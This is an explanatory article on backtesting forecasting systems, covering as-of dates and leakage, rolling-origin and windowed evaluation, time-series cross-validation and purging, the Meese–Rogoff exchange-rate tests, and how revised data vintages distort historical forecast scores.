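# Backtesting forecasting systems: time splits, their assumptions and how they fail

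## What a backtest is and what it assumes

A backtest scores a forecasting system on events that have already happened. The tester picks a past date, gives the system only information available on that date, collects its forecasts, and compares them with what happened. Economists test models of growth and inflation this way, traders test strategies, and oceanographers test wave simulations (they call it hindcasting). More recently, researchers have begun to test language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text, on questions about world events. A backtest's score is meaningful only if several assumptions hold, and these are easiest to see on a single question.

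### One question, asked on 1 March 2026

Suppose a forecaster is asked on 1 March 2026 to predict US economic growth in the first quarter of that year, with two of the quarter's three months gone. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that measures gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output), publishes a first estimate some weeks after a quarter ends and then revises it. The question therefore has to specify an estimate, so the forecaster is asked what annual rate of growth BEA's first estimate will show.

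Some useful data were available that day. On 20 February, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) had put growth in the previous quarter at 1.4 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had published job counts through January. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's statistical model, GDPNow, estimates the current quarter's growth as monthly data come in. Its estimate on 27 February was 3.0 percent, according to the bank's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026).

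Other facts did not exist yet. March had not happened, and February's jobs figure was not published until 6 March, when BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported a loss of 92,000. BEA published the answer, 2.0 percent, on 30 April in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). Some facts did exist but have since changed, as the successive releases in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) show for growth.

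| Quantity | As it stood on 1 March 2026 | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025 Q4 | 1.4% | 0.7% (13 March), 0.5% (9 April) |
| Change in jobs, December 2025 | +48,000 | −17,000 (6 March) |
| Change in jobs, January 2026 | +130,000 | +126,000 (6 March) |
| Change in jobs, February 2026 | no figure | −92,000 (6 March) |
| GDPNow estimate for 2026 Q1 | 3.0% | 2.1% (6 March), 1.2% (29 April) |
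| Growth, 2026 Q1 | no figure | 2.0% (30 April), 1.6% (28 May), 2.1% (25 June), 2.5% (30 September) |

Everything in the right-hand column is off limits to a forecaster on 1 March, including the new values for months that were already over.

The as-of date is the past date from which the forecaster must make the forecast, here 1 March. The resolution date is the date on which the outcome becomes known, here 30 April. There is a single resolution date only because the question names the first estimate. If it asked only for "growth in the first quarter", there would be four possible answers in the table. The horizon is the time between the as-of date and the event or value forecast, which is sixty days if measured to the release on 30 April.

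Language models add one more date, the training cutoff, after which a model's training text is said to contain nothing. It has no necessary connection with the as-of date. A tester in December 2026 can set the as-of date at 1 March for a model whose training text runs to June, and that text may well report the 2.0 percent. If the model's cutoff were January 2026, its training could not have included the answer. Leakage is any route by which information from after the as-of date reaches the forecaster. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calls a question "leakage-eligible" when it resolves after the as-of date but before the cutoff.

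### Fit, backtest and live test

Suppose an economist in December 2026 has a model of quarterly growth and wants to know how good it is. The economist could try three things.

The easiest way to test a forecasting model is to estimate it on all the data, including the first quarter of 2026, and compare its value for that quarter with the published one. This measures in-sample fit. Because the published number helped set the model's parameters, a close fit shows that the model can describe the data but is only weak evidence that it could have predicted them.

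Alternatively, the economist can discard everything that became known after 1 March, estimate the model on the remaining data, produce a forecast, and only then look at the 2.0 percent. This is a backtest, which economists call a pseudo-out-of-sample test. It is "pseudo" because the economist already has the outcome, even though the model doesn't use it.

The economist can instead run a live test by recording a forecast for a quarter whose growth nobody has yet measured, then waiting for the outcome. GDPNow's 3.0 percent forecast was tested this way. It was public on 27 February, two months before the outcome, and turned out to be one percentage point too high. To keep such records clean, the Atlanta Fed does not change the model's code between the first estimate for a quarter and BEA's publication of the growth figure (*GDPNow*, 2026).

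*Selecting time-series hyperparameters with the artificial jackknife* (2020) states the distinction formally. Let *s* be the last observation used to estimate the model, *T* the last observation available, and *u* the period being forecast. The forecast is in-sample if *u* ≤ *s*, pseudo-out-of-sample if *s* < *u* ≤ *T*, and truly out-of-sample if *u* > *T*. This definition orders observations by the period they describe, not by when an agency published them, so a data set cut off at the right quarter can still contain figures that nobody had at the time.

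### How to score a forecast

For a forecast that is a number, the usual score is the mean squared error: square each gap between forecast and outcome, then average. GDPNow's last estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 3.0 percent, against a first official estimate of 1.4, and its last estimate for the following quarter was 1.2, against 2.0. Over those two quarters the mean squared error is

((3.0 − 1.4)² + (1.2 − 2.0)²) / 2 = (2.56 + 0.64) / 2 = 1.60.

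The square root, about 1.26, puts the error back into percentage points. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the forecast is a probability, and the standard score is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Imagine a forecaster on 1 March who gives an 80 percent chance that the first estimate will exceed 1.5 percent, which it did, and a 60 percent chance that it will exceed 2.5 percent, which it did not. The Brier score is

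((0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20.

Answering 50 percent to everything earns exactly 0.25.

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it actually holds. If an event has true probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty, so a more skilled forecaster can't reduce it. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, it is 0.21.

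A Brier score of 0.20 therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing how hard the questions were. For this reason, Zhang and Stadie score models against a crowd of human forecasters, subtracting the model's squared error from the crowd's on the same question. If the crowd had given a 70 percent chance to growth above 1.5 percent, the forecaster above would have scored 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05 on that question.

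### Why people backtest

The live test is the ideal procedure, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls it the gold standard, but it can take months or years. GDP growth is an extreme case because BEA publishes only four first estimates a year, so collecting fifty-six outcomes takes fourteen years. A computer can run a model over fifty-six past quarters in an afternoon. A developer who wants to know whether a recent change improved a system cannot wait even until the next quarter, and a system tested live for two years has often been replaced by the end of the test.

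Recorded forecasts are also scarce. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) note that few surveys preserve people's forecasts from the time, and that the Diebold–Mariano test, a widely used statistical test of whether one set of forecasts is more accurate than another, has mostly been applied to forecasts that researchers simulated after the fact. A new model has no track record, so a backtest simulates one.

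Analysts in economics and business forecasting have long held back the latest part of a series and checked the model against it. The practice was already common when Tashman (2000) reviewed it in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*. He complained that researchers chose where to split a series, or whether to re-estimate the model as they moved forward, without analyzing those choices, which made studies hard to replicate. Finance settled on the word "backtest", which banks also use for checking their risk models against actual losses. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) follows earlier econometricians in treating out-of-sample performance as the gold standard, while Paleka and colleagues reserve that term for forecasts made before the outcome. Researchers began applying the method to language models in the 2020s, at first calling it "retrodiction" as well as "backtesting". Halawi and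 colleagues (2024) tested a system on forecasting questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) calls the method retrospective forecasting.

### What the score is meant to say

Someone who reports a backtest score claims that the system would have earned that score had somebody run it at the time. The claim is true if each forecast in the test matches the honest forecast, the one the same system would have given with only the information allowed at the as-of date. Nobody can observe the honest forecast separately, so the claim always rests partly on how the tester ran the test.

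Most readers also want to know how well the system will do next time. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) expresses this as the expected squared error of the next forecast, E[(*y*(*T*+1) − *ŷ*(*T*+1))²], where *y*(*T*+1) is the next value and *ŷ*(*T*+1) is its forecast. Nobody can compute this expectation, because the next value and the probability distribution that will produce it are both unknown. Instead, the analyst simulates forecasting on *T* past observations, using the first *R* to estimate the model. The analyst then moves through the other *P* = *T* − *R* one period at a time, forecasts each with the method meant for real use, and averages the *P* squared errors. The model may be re-estimated along the way, either on all earlier data (an expanding window) or on a recent stretch of fixed length (a rolling window). Clark and McCracken describe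 the analyst as using this average in place of the unknown expectation "with the hope" that it is informative.

GDPNow is a rare system with published error figures for both its backtest and its live forecasts. The Atlanta Fed reports a root-mean-squared error of 1.15 percentage points for a backtest covering 2000 to 2013, and 1.17 for the forecasts it tracked in real time from the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025. Each figure covers fifty-six quarters. Their similarity is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the backtest was right, because the two periods share only ten quarters, the bank improved the model along the way, and the backtest used revised data.

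### Five premises

A backtest score reliably indicates how well a system will forecast in the future only if five assumptions hold. The system must not have had access to later information, the questions must not have been chosen based on their answers, and the system must not have been tuned on the test period. If any of these three assumptions fails, nobody could have achieved the score at the time. The test must also include enough outcomes to measure the system's skill, and conditions must not have changed so much that past performance is a poor guide to future performance.

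1. **Nothing later than the as-of date reached the forecaster.** "The forecaster" has to include everything that shaped the forecast: the data tables, the search results, the text on which a language model was trained, and the person who designed the system and remembers how things turned out. In the example the system must see growth of 1.4 percent for the end of 2025, because that was the figure on 1 March, even though the later 0.5 percent is closer to what BEA now believes.

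2. **Nobody chose the questions by their outcomes.** A tester in December 2026 who sits down to write questions about the previous spring will remember the jobs lost in February, and may write "Will employment fall in February?" for that reason. On 1 March that would have been one of many possible questions, most of them duller. A useful check is whether somebody standing at the as-of date could have drawn up the same list, without knowing which questions would later prove interesting or even answerable.

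3. **The test period holds enough independent outcomes to tell skill from luck.** Scored on the first quarter of 2026 alone, GDPNow's last estimate has a squared error of 0.64. On the quarter before, it is 2.56, four times as much, from the same model a few weeks earlier. Adding questions helps only if they turn on different events. Twenty questions about whether growth will exceed 1.0 percent, 1.1 percent and so on up the scale all depend on one number in one press release.

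4. **Nobody selected or tuned the system on the test period.** An analyst might build two hundred versions of a model, run each through the years 2000 to 2013 with scrupulously dated data, and report the best. Every single forecast would be clean. But the analyst used the outcomes of those years to choose the version, and nobody living through them could have made that choice. This is why a backtest can mislead even when no forbidden fact ever reached the model.

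5. **The past resembles the future in which the system will be used.** A score belongs to a period, a kind of question and a horizon. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025 BLS could not collect October's consumer prices, and BEA filled the hole with an average of September and November. A test period with no such gap in it gives no hint of how a system will cope with the next one. Nor does a good score at a horizon of one day, such as GDPNow's last estimate before a release, carry over to a horizon of a year.

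## How to split a record by time

For each forecast, a tester has to decide which part of the record the model may use, so that it has no access to later information. Suppose a shop owner has 36 months of sales figures and uses the latest monthly figures to forecast total sales over the next three months. The owner wants to run a backtest to find out how large the errors would have been in the past.

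1. Choose the first as-of date, here the end of month 24.
2. Estimate the model on the data up to that date.
3. Forecast total sales for months 25 to 27.
4. Compare the forecast with the actual total and record the error.
5. Move the as-of date to the end of month 25, add that month's figures, and forecast months 26 to 28.
6. Continue until the outcomes run out, then average the squared errors.

The last possible as-of date is the end of month 33, because a three-month total from any later date would run past month 36. The owner therefore gets ten forecasts. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, give the general count as *P* − τ + 1, where *P* is the number of observations after the first as-of date and τ is the horizon in periods. Here that is 12 − 3 + 1 = 10.

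Forecasters call the as-of date the forecast origin and the whole procedure rolling-origin evaluation. Other fields call it time-series cross-validation, prequential evaluation or walk-forward testing. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to common mistakes in such tests, lists Armstrong and Grohman (1972) among the first to describe it.

### The last usable row

In step 2, it is easy to include training rows whose outcomes are not yet known. To estimate the model, the owner arranges the record in rows. Row 10 holds the figures available at the end of month 10 and the outcome that the model should learn to predict, which is total sales over months 11 to 13. At the end of month 24, the last usable training row is row 21, whose outcome covers months 22 to 24. Row 22 still lacks the sales of month 25. In Clark and McCracken's formulas, the sum over training rows stops at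 *t* − τ, where *t* is the as-of date and τ is the forecast horizon. Here that is 24 − 3 = 21.

In a live forecast, nobody can train a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet, because those cells are empty. In a backtest, the file already holds all 36 months, so a program that selects "every row up to month 24" includes rows 22, 23 and 24 with their outcomes filled in. Row 24 contains the total that the model is about to forecast, row 23 contains two of that total's three months, and row 22 contains one. The tester prevents this with a gap, leaving out the τ − 1 rows just before the row from which the model forecasts, here rows 22 and 23.

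Later data can also leak into the training set before anyone splits the record. If the owner smooths the series, rescales it or removes its seasonal pattern using all 36 months, the later months affect every earlier row. Computing these adjustments from the training months alone, and recomputing them as the as-of date moves, prevents this. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes another leak, which can occur when one model learns from many series. In the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, the series were not aligned in time, so the training part of one could include a shock, such as a recession, that the model then had to forecast in another.

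The same guide warns that a model's actual forecast horizon can be shorter than its stated one. A "one-day-ahead" model that uses averages over the whole day cannot run before midnight. If its users work from nine to five, they effectively get a same-day forecast.

### Fixed, expanding and rolling windows

As the as-of date moves forward, the tester must choose which months the model learns from. Under the fixed scheme, the tester estimates the model once, on the first *R* observations, and keeps those parameters for every forecast. The alternative is to re-estimate at every as-of date, on either an expanding window (Clark and McCracken call this scheme recursive) or a rolling one of *R* observations. For the shop, the training rows are these:

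| As-of date | Forecast covers | Fixed | Expanding | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 24 | Months 25–27 | Rows 1–21 | Rows 1–21 | Rows 1–21 |
| End of month 25 | Months 26–28 | Rows 1–21 | Rows 1–22 | Rows 2–22 |
| End of month 33 | Months 34–36 | Rows 1–21 | Rows 1–30 | Rows 10–30 |

An expanding window suits short series, where every observation counts. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses one for this reason and reports that most practitioners favour it. A rolling window suits a series whose behaviour changes, because the model stops learning from conditions that no longer hold, but the smaller sample makes the parameter estimates noisier. The choice hardly matters for methods such as exponential smoothing, which give the distant past very little weight. A tester with a short series can start with an expanding window and switch to a rolling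 one once the series is long enough.

The fixed scheme takes little compute and is realistic for a system that its operators don't update between forecasts, but a single unlucky estimate affects every forecast in the test. *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (West and McCracken, 1995) shows that, for a regression with a constant term in large samples, the variance of the average forecast error under the fixed scheme is 1 + *P*/*R* times what it would be if the true parameters were known. In the shop's record, *P* is half the size of *R*, so the factor is 1.5. Under the expanding scheme the factor is exactly 1, because the effects of estimation error cancel.

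Where to put the first as-of date is less settled. An earlier date gives more forecasts (a larger *P*), and so more evidence about accuracy, but it leaves less data for estimating the parameters (a smaller *R*), which probably makes the forecasts worse. Clark and McCracken found little guidance on the best division. *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* (Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2015) notes that most studies set aside a fixed proportion of the sample, and proposes giving different weights to the errors from an expanding window. This has some appeal because the earliest forecasts in such a test use the least data.

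### One origin or many

Tashman examined several more design choices, including whether to move the as-of date at all. With a fixed origin, the shop's owner would forecast each of the next twelve months from the end of month 24. That yields a single error for each horizon, and the average mixes a forecast one month ahead with a forecast twelve months ahead, which may depend on quite different things. The average also reflects whatever was peculiar about that one year. Competitions often use a fixed origin anyway, because the organisers can withhold all the outcomes, which prevents leakage.

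Moving the origin gives several errors at each horizon. The R Project's documentation for a rolling-origin program uses the example of a series of 25 observations, forecast one to three steps ahead. Starting at observation 15 gives eight origins and eight forecasts at every horizon. Starting at observation 17 also gives eight origins, with two more observations for the first estimate, but the series ends before all the forecasts from the last two origins can be checked. The tester can then check eight one-step, seven two-step and six three-step forecasts, so the errors at different horizons no longer come from the same set of origins.

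Tashman also distinguished updating a model, which means feeding it new observations while keeping its parameters fixed, from recalibrating it, which means estimating the parameters again. Standard software for classical methods usually recalibrates at every step. Machine-learning models take more computation to train, so their users mostly update them and retrain occasionally. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compares continuous, periodic and no retraining for ten models on both accuracy and the computation required. A backtest should retrain on the same schedule as the system it is meant to describe. If frequent retraining helps, a backtest that retrains every week overstates the accuracy of a system that will be retrained once a year.

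The remaining choice is whether to use one test period or several. For an individual series, Tashman recommended several, along with a moving origin and recalibration. A model that is more accurate than other models in a calm period may not be in a turbulent one, and a single test period can't show this. Reporting only the start date that gives the best results amounts to tuning on the test period.

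### Why not split at random

Outside forecasting, the usual way to test a model is cross-validation. The tester shuffles the rows, divides them into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. This uses the data efficiently, because every row contributes to both training and testing. The method assumes that knowing one row reveals nothing about the error in another, which is usually false for neighbouring months.

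If a price moves each month by a random step with variance σ², the best forecast is always "no change". Its expected squared error is σ² one month ahead and 3σ² three months ahead. When a random split hides month 10 but leaves months 9 and 11 in the training data, a model can fill the gap with the average of the two neighbours. Its error is then half the difference between two random steps, with an expected square of σ²/2. The model therefore looks twice as accurate as the best possible one-month forecast and six times as accurate as the best three-month forecast. In a random five-part split, both neighbours of a hidden month are in the training data about 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

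Trends cause a related error. Suppose sales rise by 10 every month and the model predicts the value of the nearest month in its training data. After a random split, it will usually be off by 10. If the owner trains it on the first 24 months and uses it to predict month 36, it will be off by 120. Many machine-learning models behave somewhat like this because they interpolate well within their training data but extrapolate poorly beyond it.

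The distortion can be smaller with real models and still matter. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested a neural network designed for sequences with and without deliberate leakage. Ten-fold cross-validation was the most vulnerable of the three validation methods, and in some setups leakage changed the root-mean-squared error by more than 20.5 percent.

#### The exception for autoregressive models

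Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, proved that ordinary cross-validation is valid in one important case. A purely autoregressive model predicts a series only from its own recent values, for example

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*y*(*t*−1) + *b*₂*y*(*t*−2) + *e*(*t*),

where *e*(*t*) is the part that the model leaves unexplained. Each row holds one month's value and the two before it. Such a model cannot average a month's two neighbours, because it looks only backward. If the errors are also uncorrelated, the error in a test row has no connection with the errors in the training rows, and the order of the rows stops mattering.

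For cross-validation to be reliable, the model must include enough past values. Omitting one that matters leaves correlated errors, and cross-validation then understates the true error. The Ljung–Box test can check for this correlation. The series must also be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Methods that carry a running memory along the series, such as exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks, do not meet these conditions.

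*A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) showed that some bias generally remains even under those conditions. The result covers vector autoregressions, which apply the same kind of model to several series at once, and models with martingale-like errors, which past data cannot predict. For example, month 10's value is the outcome of one row and a predictor in the next two, so if the first row is held out, training on the next two still uses its outcome. The bias is a finite-sample problem, and cross-validation is most attractive for short series. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, written before Lusompa's result, recommends ordinary cross-validation for short series, after checks for leftover correlation and changing behaviour, and a rolling origin otherwise.

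For series that do change over time, the experiments in *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* favoured tests that preserve the order of the data. The 2022 guide criticises these experiments because their models made no allowance for changing behaviour, and so were poor under any test. If the tester first removes a trend and what remains is stationary, cross-validation can work on the remainder, but this requires knowing what kind of change the series contains. A rolling origin requires less of this knowledge, although it too will understate future errors if an abrupt break comes after the test period.

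#### Purging and embargoes

Finance researchers often want more test data than a single pass through history provides. Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed in 2017, tests on blocks from anywhere in the record and deletes the training rows that overlap them.

The shop's record has 33 complete rows. Suppose the owner holds out rows 13 to 15 as the test block. Their outcomes cover months 14 to 18. Purging removes rows 11 and 12, whose outcomes reach into month 14 or 15, and rows 16 and 17, whose outcomes include month 18. Purging keeps row 18 because its outcome starts in month 19, but its predictors include the sales of month 18, which form part of a test outcome. An embargo deals with such connections by removing a few more rows after the test block. A typical embargo of 5 percent of the record would remove rows 18 and 19, leaving 24 rows for training.

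A more elaborate version divides the record into six blocks and holds out every possible pair, which makes 15 splits. Each block is tested five times, so the tester can assemble the results into five complete test histories instead of one. But most of these splits train the model on data from after a test block. Purging and embargoes remove direct overlap between training and test data, but the model can still learn from year five how things worked in year two. The scores therefore estimate how well a method captures a stable relationship. Unlike a rolling-origin test, they do not show what someone could have achieved at the time.

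### Forecasts that are handed their inputs

Even when a record is split correctly, the tester must decide where the model's inputs come from. Suppose an ice-cream seller's model predicts next month's sales from next month's temperature. In real use the seller has to forecast the temperature first, but in a backtest the actual temperature is on file. If the model uses a temperature forecast made at the as-of date, its sales forecast is ex ante, and the test measures the accuracy the seller could have achieved at the time. If the tester supplies the actual temperature, the sales forecast is ex post, and the test measures only how well the model converts temperature into sales. Supplying the actual temperature is leakage, and it normally makes the model look more accurate than it would be in real use.

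*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), one of the best-known backtests in economics, deliberately used ex post forecasts. It tested three leading models that explain a currency's value by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and in one case also by trade balances. Many such models fitted past data well. Meese and Rogoff compared the models' forecasts with a no-change forecast, in which the predicted rate a year ahead is today's rate.

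Their monthly data covered the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a weighted basket of currencies from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. They first estimated each model on data through November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they moved forward a month, re-estimated with a rolling window and forecast again. In the notation above, *R* is 45 and *P* is 55, which allows 55 one-month forecasts and 44 twelve-month ones. They used data without seasonal adjustment, partly because standard adjustment methods use later months.

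In the main comparison, no model had a lower root-mean-squared error than the no-change forecast at any horizon. The no-change forecast was itself poor, with errors for the yen of 3.70 percent at one month and 18.3 percent at twelve. A few variants slightly beat it for particular currencies. With a different measure of expected inflation, for example, two models beat it for the mark at one month, by 0.02 and 0.05 percentage points, but did worse than it at longer horizons. The overall result held when the test started in November 1978 or ended in November 1980.

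All these models received the actual future values of their inputs. Meese and Rogoff did this so that nobody could defend the theories by blaming a loss on inputs that were hard to predict. Had the models won, a critic could have objected that nobody in 1977 knew the money supplies of 1978, so the win was little evidence that the models could forecast. A leak that favours a system casts doubt only on good scores. These models lost despite the leak, which strengthens the conclusion.

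This reasoning assumes that actual inputs help at least as much as forecast ones would, which is usually true but not guaranteed. Neely and Sarno (2002), in *How Well Do Monetary Fundamentals Forecast Exchange Rates?*, cite an exception from Faust, Rogers and Wright, who found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts of money and output, made at the time, predicted exchange rates better than the actual values did. Perhaps currencies respond to what people expect, and the Fed's forecasts were closer to those expectations than the eventual figures, which statisticians also revise.

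Losing a backtest also doesn't prove a theory false. As Clark and McCracken point out, a true model can forecast worse than a simpler one if its parameters come from too little data, and 45 months is not much. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff took a range of plausible coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. The models still failed to beat a forecast of no change at horizons under twelve months, though they occasionally beat it at longer ones, so Meese and Rogoff doubted that estimation error was the main problem.

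Later work has weakened the result without overturning it. Meese and Rogoff's follow-up, *Was it Real?*, found that the dollar models did somewhat less badly in the early 1980s. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list papers, several of them their own, in which models based on the Taylor rule (a formula linking a central bank's interest rate to inflation and economic output) beat the no-change forecast. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026), from the US Office of Financial Research, tried about a dozen methods on markets including foreign exchange and found returns close to unforecastable with all of them. But those methods used only each series' own past, so the study did not retest the economic theories that Meese and Rogoff examined.

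## Data as they stood at the time: revisions and release delays

The shop's sales figures don't change once a month is over, so deleting everything after month 24 leaves exactly what the owner knew on that date. Most official statistics are revised after they are first published. If a tester downloads US output figures today and deletes every quarter after the first quarter of 1977, many of the remaining figures will be ones nobody had in 1977.

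One reason is that BEA publishes its growth figures late and then revises them. The revisions continue for years because better sources, such as tax records, usually arrive only the following year. BEA published growth for the first quarter of 2000 on 27 April 2000, revised it in May, June and July, and planned further revisions for the next three Julys.

Agencies also change definitions. In October 1999 BEA began to count the software that businesses buy as investment instead of an office expense, and that month's revisions raised average growth over the previous two decades. Sometimes statisticians recalculate old figures without new facts about the period, as when they update seasonal adjustments each year.

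### Vintages

A vintage is a data set exactly as it was published on a given date. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, describe how they and their assistants at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia rebuilt the vintages of the main US economic series, largely by typing in figures from old printed reports. Their collection has one vintage per quarter from November 1965 on, and each contains the data an analyst could have seen on the fifteenth of the vintage's month.

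Arranged side by side, the vintages of one series form a triangle. This corner of the table for real output (total output adjusted for inflation, in billions of dollars) comes from Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*:

| Quarter described | Nov 1965 vintage | Feb 1966 vintage | May 1966 vintage | Feb 2004 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 Q3 | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,214.1 |
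| 1965 Q4 | none | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,291.8 |
| 1966 Q1 | none | none | 633.8 | 3,372.3 |

Each column contains the figures an analyst had on that date, and each row shows how the figure for one quarter changed over time. A backtest with an as-of date of 15 February 1966 may use the February 1966 column but nothing to its right. The figures in the last column are about five times larger mainly because BEA now measures output in the prices of a later year.

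Growth in the last quarter of 1965, at an annual rate, was (621.7 / 613.0)⁴ − 1 = 5.8 percent in the February 1966 vintage, 7.6 percent in the May 1966 vintage and 10.0 percent in the 2004 vintage. Both numbers in the ratio have to come from the same vintage. A tester who collects the first published figure for every quarter would divide 621.7 by 609.1 and get growth of 8.5 percent, which matches no vintage. Ready-made data sets can contain such mixtures. Swanson (1995), in *Forecasting Using First Available Versus Fully Revised Economic Time Series Data*, warns that many series in CITIBASE, a database economists commonly used at the time, combined preliminary figures with repeatedly revised ones.

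The figures can keep moving for decades. Here is growth in the first quarter of 1977, as Croushore and Stark traced it:

| Vintage | Growth, 1977 Q1 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1977 | 5.2% | first estimate |
| August 1977 | 7.5% | annual revision |
| August 1978 | 7.3% | tax returns and other new data |
| August 1979 | 8.9% | more records |
| Late 1980 | 9.6% | major revision of the accounts |
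| August 1982 | 8.9% | minor change |
| February 1986 | 5.6% | major revision |
| Late 1991 | 6.0% | major revision |
| February 1996 | 5.3% | new method of adjusting for prices |
| May 1997 | 4.9% | new data on wealth |
| Early 2000 | 5.0% | slight revision |

This quarter is an extreme case, but sizeable revisions are normal. For quarters between 1965 and 1999, only about one in four first estimates were within half a percentage point of the latest figure. Revisions don't always average out over longer periods. Business investment grew by 5.7 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s according to the 1995 vintage, but by 2.7 percent according to the 1999 vintage.

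Data revisions can make a past forecasting problem look easier than it was. In early October 1992, US policymakers were worried that the recovery from recession was stalling, because the published figures put growth at 2.9 percent in the first quarter and 1.5 percent in the second. By 2000, those figures had been revised to 4.3 and 4.0 percent. A model tested on the revised figures would start with evidence of a healthy economy that nobody had in 1992.

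### What revisions do to a forecast

Revisions change a model's inputs, the coefficients estimated from them, and sometimes the model's form, such as how many past quarters it uses. Suppose a model predicts next quarter's growth as 2 plus 0.3 times this quarter's. It forecasts 3.6 percent if given the May 1977 figure of 5.2, but 4.7 percent if given the August 1979 figure of 8.9. Re-estimating the model on the 1979 vintage would probably change the 2 and the 0.3 as well.

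Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, measured the combined effect on a simple model that predicts growth from the previous four quarters. Starting in November 1965 and using an expanding window, they forecast average growth over the next four quarters at each date, once with the data vintage available then and once with the August 1999 vintage cut off at that date. Individual forecasts could differ greatly. In a similar exercise, the model forecast a 3.0 percent fall in output with the data of May 1975 and a 1.3 percent rise with later data. Over the whole test, however, the root-mean-squared error was 2.38 percentage points with the data of the time and 2.40 with the revised data.

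The revised data gave no advantage in this test, possibly because the model was so inaccurate that revisions were small beside its errors. Within individual five-year periods, however, the difference rose to around 0.2 points. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, also found that error measures can be deceptively low on the latest data, and that tests covering only about five years are sensitive to the choice of vintage.

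Even in the right vintage, the oldest figures have been revised many times, while the newest are first estimates. A model trained on the whole column therefore learns mostly from heavily revised figures but must forecast from first estimates. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger argue that analysts should generally avoid this common practice and instead build each training row from the figures available at that row's date. Doing so clearly improved the forecasts of their model, which predicts GDP growth from monthly output, jobs and retail sales.

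### Which vintage to score against

The tester also has to decide which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. If one forecaster had predicted growth of 5 percent for the first quarter of 1977 and another 9 percent, the first would have been closer to the published figure in May 1977, the second from August 1977 until 1985, and the first again from 1986.

*Data Vintages and Measuring Forecast Model Performance* (Robertson and Tallman, 1998) recommends scoring forecasts against a figure published soon after the period being forecast. People who use forecasts won't wait ten years to judge them, and a forecaster can't be expected to foresee that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) will reclassify software. The argument for using the latest vintage instead is that it contains the least measurement error and so comes closest to what happened. Either choice can be reasonable, depending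 on what the forecast is for, but the tester should make it before seeing the scores.

The choice had a larger effect than the input data in the 2001 experiment by Croushore and Stark. These are the root-mean-squared errors of the same model:

| Outcome used for scoring | Inputs as they stood at the time | Revised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 vintage | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Figure one year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
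| Last vintage before the next major revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |

Changing the vintage of the inputs changes the error by at most 0.05, while changing the vintage of the outcome changes it by more than 0.4. Published errors for two models are therefore comparable only if the testers scored both against the same vintage of the outcome.

### The index that predicted recessions afterwards

The US index of leading economic indicators is a well-known case of revised data making forecasts look more accurate than they were. The index combines monthly series that tend to turn before the economy does, such as building permits, stock prices and new claims for unemployment insurance. The Commerce Department published it until 1995, when the Conference Board, a private research organisation, took it over.

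On a November 1995 chart of the index of leading indicators, a decline comes before every recession since the late 1940s. Croushore compares this with the index as published in September 1974, which was still rising ten months into a US recession. The Commerce Department later changed how it built the index and recalculated the earlier months. In the December 1989 version, the index for 1973 and 1974 turns down in time to predict the recession.

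Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested whether the index helped to predict industrial production, the output of factories, mines and utilities. Adding the revised index to a model that used only past industrial production improved the forecasts substantially. The improvement disappeared when they used the index as it stood at each date. They suspected that the Commerce Department had chosen the index's components and weights to fit past business cycles. If so, the revised values for 1974 reflected knowledge of the 1974 recession, even though they were dated correctly.

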